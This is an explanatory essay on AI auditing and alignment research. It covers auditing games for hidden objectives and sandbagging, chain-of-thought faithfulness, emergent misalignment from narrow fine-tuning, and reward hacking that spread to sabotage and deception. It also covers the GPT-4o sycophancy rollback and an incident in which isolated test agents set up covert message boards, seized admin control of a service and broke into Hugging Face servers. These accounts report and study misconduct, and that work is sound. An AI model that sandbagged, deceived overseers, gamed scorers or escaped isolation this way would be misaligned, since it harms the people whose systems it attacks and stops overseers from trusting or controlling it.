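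Despite its title, the post doesn't test whether the neurons are readable. A network could need 286,000 neurons per token, each with a clear meaning, or only a few hundred that nobody can interpret. The group invited Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes and announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

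## Tests of whether people can find hidden flaws and learn machine concepts

Readable neurons would be most useful for safety if they helped people find a flaw that nobody had told them about. Researchers test this skill with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can check the second team's answer because it knows the flaw. Nobody can do that with an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws.

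### Human investigators

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, and four teams of people investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but every model in the game was flawed, so the game couldn't show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

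In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators tried to pick out sandbagging models from a group that also included sound ones, and they mostly failed. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, and it matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The game came largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

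A team of three or four investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on five models, two of which were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes on the activations. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The probes worked better than the prompts and transcripts, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to trust.

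The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. If a model's score jumps after training on a single correct answer, it may have been holding back. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but harmless models sometimes improved too. Their final score was two out of five, the same as if they had labeled every model a sandbagger.

The first result shows that a serious effort with current methods can fail badly, but one team and five models are too few to establish a failure rate. The result also doesn't prove that the investigators were worse than chance, because coin tosses would get at most one of the five models right about 19% of the time.

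A more hopeful result from the same experiment was that training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Developers could therefore train all models this way before testing them, without first working out which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance they trained into the models directly may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The method also needs tasks for which someone can supply a correct answer.

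### AI investigators

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

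With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different texts for the model under investigation to continue.

Another tool made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When this model wrote users' messages, the users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, but with the tool it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had been trained.

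Tools that read or altered activations did worse than these. Sparse autoencoders added little overall. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two tools that used only the model's text reached 15. A method meant to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, because models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

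Interpretability's poor results were partly due to the investigator agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have identified the cheating from the same features. The experiment tests each tool together with its user, so the ranking of the tools may change as investigators improve.

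Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future models will resemble, and they suspect that flaws planted by narrow training are easier to find than flaws that emerge more diffusely.

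Some audits may fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Only seven passed. These findings may not apply to AuditBench's main results, which come from models built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

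The paper's own detection method, which retrains a model while limiting how many parameters can change, worked on all seven models, but these were the ones with the clearest flaws. Even for similar models, seven out of seven is compatible with a true success rate of about 65%.

An AI investigator that can run code might also find the answer by looking inside the tool it uses to query a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in models that make medical predictions. It was supposed to work only by sending inputs and reading the predictions. The experimenters recorded every call and read the ones in which its code had tried to look inside the tool. Without this check, they couldn't have known whether a correct answer came from the queries.

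### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

Reading a model's chain of thought would be a much easier way to audit it, provided the text is faithful to what produced the answer. To test this, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a model answers C to 20 of 100 questions without the hint and to 60 with it, so the hint changed about 40 answers. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 8 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 20%.

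Chen and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which reviews their work and several later studies, reports that the models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also describes a 2026 study in which Young tested 12 downloadable models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. The models' faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

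Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a bad hint conflicts with the rest of the working, so the model has to address it, while a good hint fits in unnoticed. If so, the high rate for harmful hints is weak evidence of how often a model would acknowledge bad advice that it simply follows.

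Chen's and Young's tests used different models and may have used different standards for what counts as admitting to a hint, so their results don't show that models became much more faithful between the two. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about the problem of differing standards. If a chain of thought notes that the professor suggests C and then argues for C on medical grounds, one judge might count that as an admission, while another might require the text to say that the suggestion changed the answer.

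*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between a model's chain of thought and its final answer. A patient who sees only the answer can miss a reason given in the chain of thought.

Training can make models' written reasoning even less faithful to how they reach their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites 2026 experiments in which rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning explains the answer. The paper also cites work in which researchers corrupted individual reasoning steps and found that steps after the first 70–85% of the chain no longer influenced the answer.

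Still, an unfaithful chain of thought can be useful, as Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post called *CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness*. The chain of thought helped Google DeepMind's researchers explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script, although they had to test the explanation by changing the prompt. Hints are also an unusually hard case, because a model can copy "C" without any working. A long calculation is probably harder to do without writing down intermediate results, so the text may reveal more there. But an auditor learns much less from finding nothing suspicious in the text than from finding a confession.

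### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Auditors usually look for things they already have words for, such as flattery. To understand a system that is better than any person at its task, people may have to learn ideas that are new to them. Chess is convenient for testing whether they can, because programs have long played better than people and centuries of recorded games show what people already know.

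DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

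AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with inferior ones and searched for a direction in its activations that distinguished them at every step. They kept as many of the direction's numbers at zero as possible. If the activations were (3, 1) on the chosen continuation and (1, 1) on an inferior one, the direction (1, 0) would score them 3 and 1. Such a direction might represent something AlphaZero selects moves to increase.

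Most directions found this way are familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them consistently better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

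Four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved four new ones for each of the same concepts. They received no name or explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

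| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the apparently wasted move lets White give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

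The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their count of 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses implies at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. The gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group. When the researchers taught concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked that it learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen for a concept. They didn't run this check on the grandmasters, who may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

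### Concepts that people may be unable to grasp

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Such distinctions differ from ideas that are merely new. Someone who has never heard of a mermaid can still understand the idea if they know what a woman and a fish are. The paper's hypothetical example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a certain cadence in music, an exception in a law and a late branch in a computer program. "A broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using something more exact that nobody can name.

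Pierucci and colleagues argue partly by counting. A network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of dividing those states into two groups. Twenty neurons that can only be on or off have about a million states, so specifying one of these divisions typically takes about a million bits, or 150,000 characters of text. Most possible distinctions therefore have no short description. The same is true of 20 light switches, so the count alone doesn't show that a network contains alien ideas. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that lack a short description.

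Their point about methods is more persuasive. Probes need labelled examples, and researchers usually judge even an automatically discovered feature by whether they can name it. Researchers who search with human concepts will mostly find human concepts. McGrath's result is open to this objection, because finding many familiar ideas in AlphaZero doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones it contains.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly, changing it must affect what the model does, and descriptions of it must remain weak or unstable while the structure itself stays the same. The last test is hard to interpret, because a failed description may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one. For years the best description of one neuron in InceptionV1 was "cats and cars", until Cammarata noticed the V shapes. The network that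 adds modulo 113 would presumably have looked alien to anyone who didn't know trigonometry.

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter, a computational biologist, worries that people may not understand what AI systems produce, which he treats as a separate problem from seeing what happens inside them. AI systems doing science might make discoveries in terms people can't follow, and laboratories and regulators can't use results they can't interpret. Carter recognises that understanding is a matter of degree. Doctors prescribe the diabetes drug metformin without fully understanding how it works, and grandmasters have become stronger by studying chess engines whose moves they can't always explain. He wants researchers to build systems specifically to explain AI discoveries to people.

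The chess study doesn't refute the idea of alien concepts, partly because the researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples. They may have thrown out the ones that people would find hardest. The grandmasters also didn't have to say what they had learned. The researchers describe the concepts tentatively, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles they use to illustrate one concept have in common.

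A better experiment would start with internal structures that pass the first two of Pierucci's tests, without first selecting the teachable ones. Experts would study examples of each structure, while a comparison group studied random examples from the same system. Both groups would predict when the structure is active in new cases and what happens when researchers change it. The experts would then explain the concept in words to people who had seen no examples, and those people would take the same test. If they did well, the concept would have a human equivalent. If only the experts did well, people could learn the concept but not yet put it into words, which may be true of the grandmasters now. Pierucci and colleagues would have good evidence for their view if some structures kept their effects on the model but no expert could learn them after long training, while the same experts learned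 equally complicated human concepts. Even then, someone might find the right description later.

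## Experiments in which well-meant training had unexpected effects

Training can change a model in ways that nobody planned, unlike the flaws that researchers plant for auditing games. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learned to write insecure code and then also praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice. They first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

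### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset had 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers included no warning. After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected.

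The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When a user complained about a husband, for example, the model suggested hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. These rates don't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose open-ended questions that made bad answers easy to give.

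Betley and colleagues also trained several comparison models. One group learned from secure code written for the same requests, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the intention the examples suggest. An assistant seems malicious if it slips security holes into a trusting user's program, but not if a teacher asked for them.

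### A harmful character already in the model

According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a harmful one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea at OpenAI using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

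The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Nanda considers sparse autoencoders useful for this kind of discovery, in which nobody had to name the concept in advance.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding models for giving bad advice. Rewards contain so little information that they are unlikely to have taught the models a whole malicious character from scratch. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

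In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They traced the features to web documents from a collection used for pre-training and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Together, these results are good evidence that such characters can cause the effect, though they don't show that every case works this way.

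### What deliberately bad data shows about good intentions

Betley's team found that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others, which well-meaning developers may miss if they test only the subject they trained on. The experiment isn't an example of good intentions leading to bad results, because the team chose the insecure code on purpose. But bad examples can get into well-meaning developers' data by accident, or for a good reason, such as building a model to test a company's security.

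Accidents of this kind would usually affect only a small part of the data. Betley and colleagues report that in the OpenAI experiments, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. The OpenAI team also found that 200 good examples were enough to remove it afterwards. Both results are reassuring, but they depend on which test questions were used.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated such experiments and added cues from the training data to the questions. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. Models that looked fine on the ordinary questions often gave misaligned answers when the cue was present.

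| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | 0.1% | 0.41% |

Some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The third row covers the classroom comparison, which had looked harmless in the original experiment. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, at a rate of 0.3%. The last row is more encouraging because the good conversations removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue present.

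In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would probably never think to test prompts about fishing trips.

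Harmless training examples can also have unexpected effects. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct solution to a maths problem and the model praised the user and confirmed the solution. Every example was accurate, but the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions. The researchers did this deliberately too, but well-meaning developers could easily forget to include users who are wrong.

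### Cheating on programming tests

Developers who train models to write software often reward them for passing automatic tests, but a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. For example, it might write a program that reports success before the tests have run. This is called reward hacking, and according to NIST, the US government's standards institute, developers have begun to encounter it as they train models on complex tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

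The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, and it started to deceive people and sabotage their work, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. When they asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told them it wanted to help people.

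CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes a test in which the model worked as a customer service agent. A customer's message contained a hidden offer from a group of hackers, who promised to free the model from its restrictions if it gave them secret access. The model refused, so an auditor who looked only at its actions would have passed it. But in its reasoning, it treated the offer as an opportunity and rejected it because of the risk of being caught.

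This study is closer to what well-meaning developers do than the one on insecure code, because rewarding a program that passes its tests is reasonable. It is still artificial, because the hints made the model much more likely to discover the cheats. How far the bad behavior spreads also varies between experiments. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that training meant to improve a model's capabilities can teach it exploits that carry over to new tasks.

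MacDiarmid's team then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic tasks, where a model uses software tools to do a job. The training had mostly fixed the model's behaviour in the situations it covered, so a company that tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved. Penalising bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning can likewise hide them instead of removing them.

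### Giving permission to cheat

Telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat worked much better. This reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, while The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating made it worse. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers include an instruction in the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model.

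MacDiarmid's team thinks giving the model permission to cheat works because human writing associates cheating with dishonesty in general. If the model is rewarded for cheating against instructions, training strengthens a disobedient character. If it has permission, cheating is just part of the task and has no bearing on how it should behave elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues give a related explanation based on surprise. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Suppose the model initially has a 1% chance of choosing Spanish without the instruction and a 90% chance with it. If the choice is simply between Spanish and not Spanish, training pushes the model towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it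 already gives to Spanish. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, about ten times smaller. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does little to make Spanish a general habit. A request for insecure code for a class may work in the same way.

Wichers and colleagues used the method to train a small model on a dataset in which every solution to a programming problem was a hack. With two of their four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. However, the method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, an instruction beginning "Behave as if" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

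An instruction that asks for bad behaviour during training can also become a cue that brings the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training examples came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In another experiment, on insecure code, even a request to be truth-seeking elicited misaligned answers.

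Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude. Its version may be safer than most of those in Dubiński's experiments because the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning, both of which reduced the problem. But Dubiński's team didn't test reinforcement learning, so they can't say how much of the problem remains in Anthropic's version.

### Training on written principles

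Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and use that text in training. In constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the rewritten answers. A model also uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace human ratings of harmfulness. People who compared the resulting assistant with one trained on human ratings found it less harmful at a similar level of helpfulness.

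In the J-space experiment, learning to state ethical principles also improved a model's behaviour, which gives some evidence about why such training can work. There too, narrow training had a broader effect, but in the direction the researchers wanted. The theorem on incomplete goals is a reason for caution, since a list of principles can leave something out. However, a general principle such as "avoid serious harm" covers many cases its writers didn't foresee, provided the model applies it sensibly.

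### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) gives better evidence that careful design can work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to fix in small open models, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and leaks of private information. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced flattery, political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests.

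Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. The score was based on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Chen's team calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. Going from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap. The team then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A poor result on one benchmark lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%.

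The agents never saw the test questions, and the team kept one other benchmark completely hidden from them. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Scores on the hidden benchmarks also improved for all ten problems, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. However, when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The variety of tests, which the human designers chose, therefore seems to have been important.

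Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

This comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would still be about 8 points too high on average. The result shows that agents can search through many ideas cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher), but not that they have better ideas than people who can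 experiment.

The team also found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 also did much of the checking, so it may have missed tricks that a different reviewer would have noticed.

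In a final test, agents built from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. But the agents had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the comparison probably overstates how well they did. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also needs a way to measure a problem, so it can't fix problems that nobody has thought to look for.

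### From laboratory models to deployed ones

Laboratory experiments are good for establishing causes because researchers can train two models that differ in only one respect, which companies can rarely afford to do with a full-size model. The classroom comparison, for example, showed that the request mattered as well as the code. Nobody could have learned this just by observing a finished product.

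These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often something goes wrong in deployed systems. A dataset of only insecure code probably exaggerates the danger from a few bad examples in a large and varied collection. On the other hand, a deployed model has been through many kinds of training, any of which might have left a cue that nobody knows about. Well-meant training can go wrong in a real product, as it did in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

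A clean result on the eight ordinary questions is very weak evidence of how a model will answer questions that contain a cue. Unlike outside testers, developers can look at their own training data. If they find insecure code or poisonous fish recipes there, they know which questions to try.

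## Incidents with real systems

OpenAI checked its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in four ways before releasing it, but the update made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company during a test, and in September a new model did so poorly in safety tests that OpenAI shelved it. In each case, we can compare what OpenAI intended and checked with what happened, and ask when anyone understood the cause.

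### The flattering update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two published accounts of the update, OpenAI explains that it wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and work better across many tasks. The update also changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

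OpenAI combines several rewards in training, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that each change had looked good on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 2 points to the flattering one. The honest answer still scores 2 points higher after any one change, but 2 points lower after all three.

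Before the release, OpenAI ran the combined update on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The only warning came from staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some thought this one's behaviour was "slightly off", though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

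The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. If people rate flattering answers higher, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and testing on them makes the flattery look like an improvement. Running a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. But none of the tests before release measured flattery. The case therefore differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which is about designers who leave something out of the goal.

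The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It didn't need to know the cause to take either step. However, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither account includes an estimate of how many of them acted on bad advice.

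In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, published on 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Both accounts explain the fault by what OpenAI rewarded, not by what happened inside the network. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even if the metrics were good.

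### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could design suitable safeguards, so it tested them without some of the protections that its customers' versions have. It relied instead on isolating each agent, which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

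Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

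OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company fixed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

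Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or realise how much it mattered that the agents were communicating. They seem to have treated the episode as a software fault, which they fixed, rather than as evidence about the models.

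Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, after another security alert.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out what to submit, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI ran no such check, so these agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

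The reports do agree that impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. This isn't very reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help other agents cheat. These conclusions about motive rely largely on the agents' chains of thought, which may not reflect their actual reasoning. But over several days the agents did what they wrote they would do, which makes their chains of thought harder to dismiss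 than a model's explanation of a single answer.

OpenAI looked for the cause afterwards by reviewing the chains of thought from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating and attempts to get around restrictions had become more common during training that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it found the original, copied it and received the reward. This fits the experiments in which models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI trained a second model without those rewards and found that it behaved better.

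### Investigators who had to rely on AI

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If the average transcript was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all.

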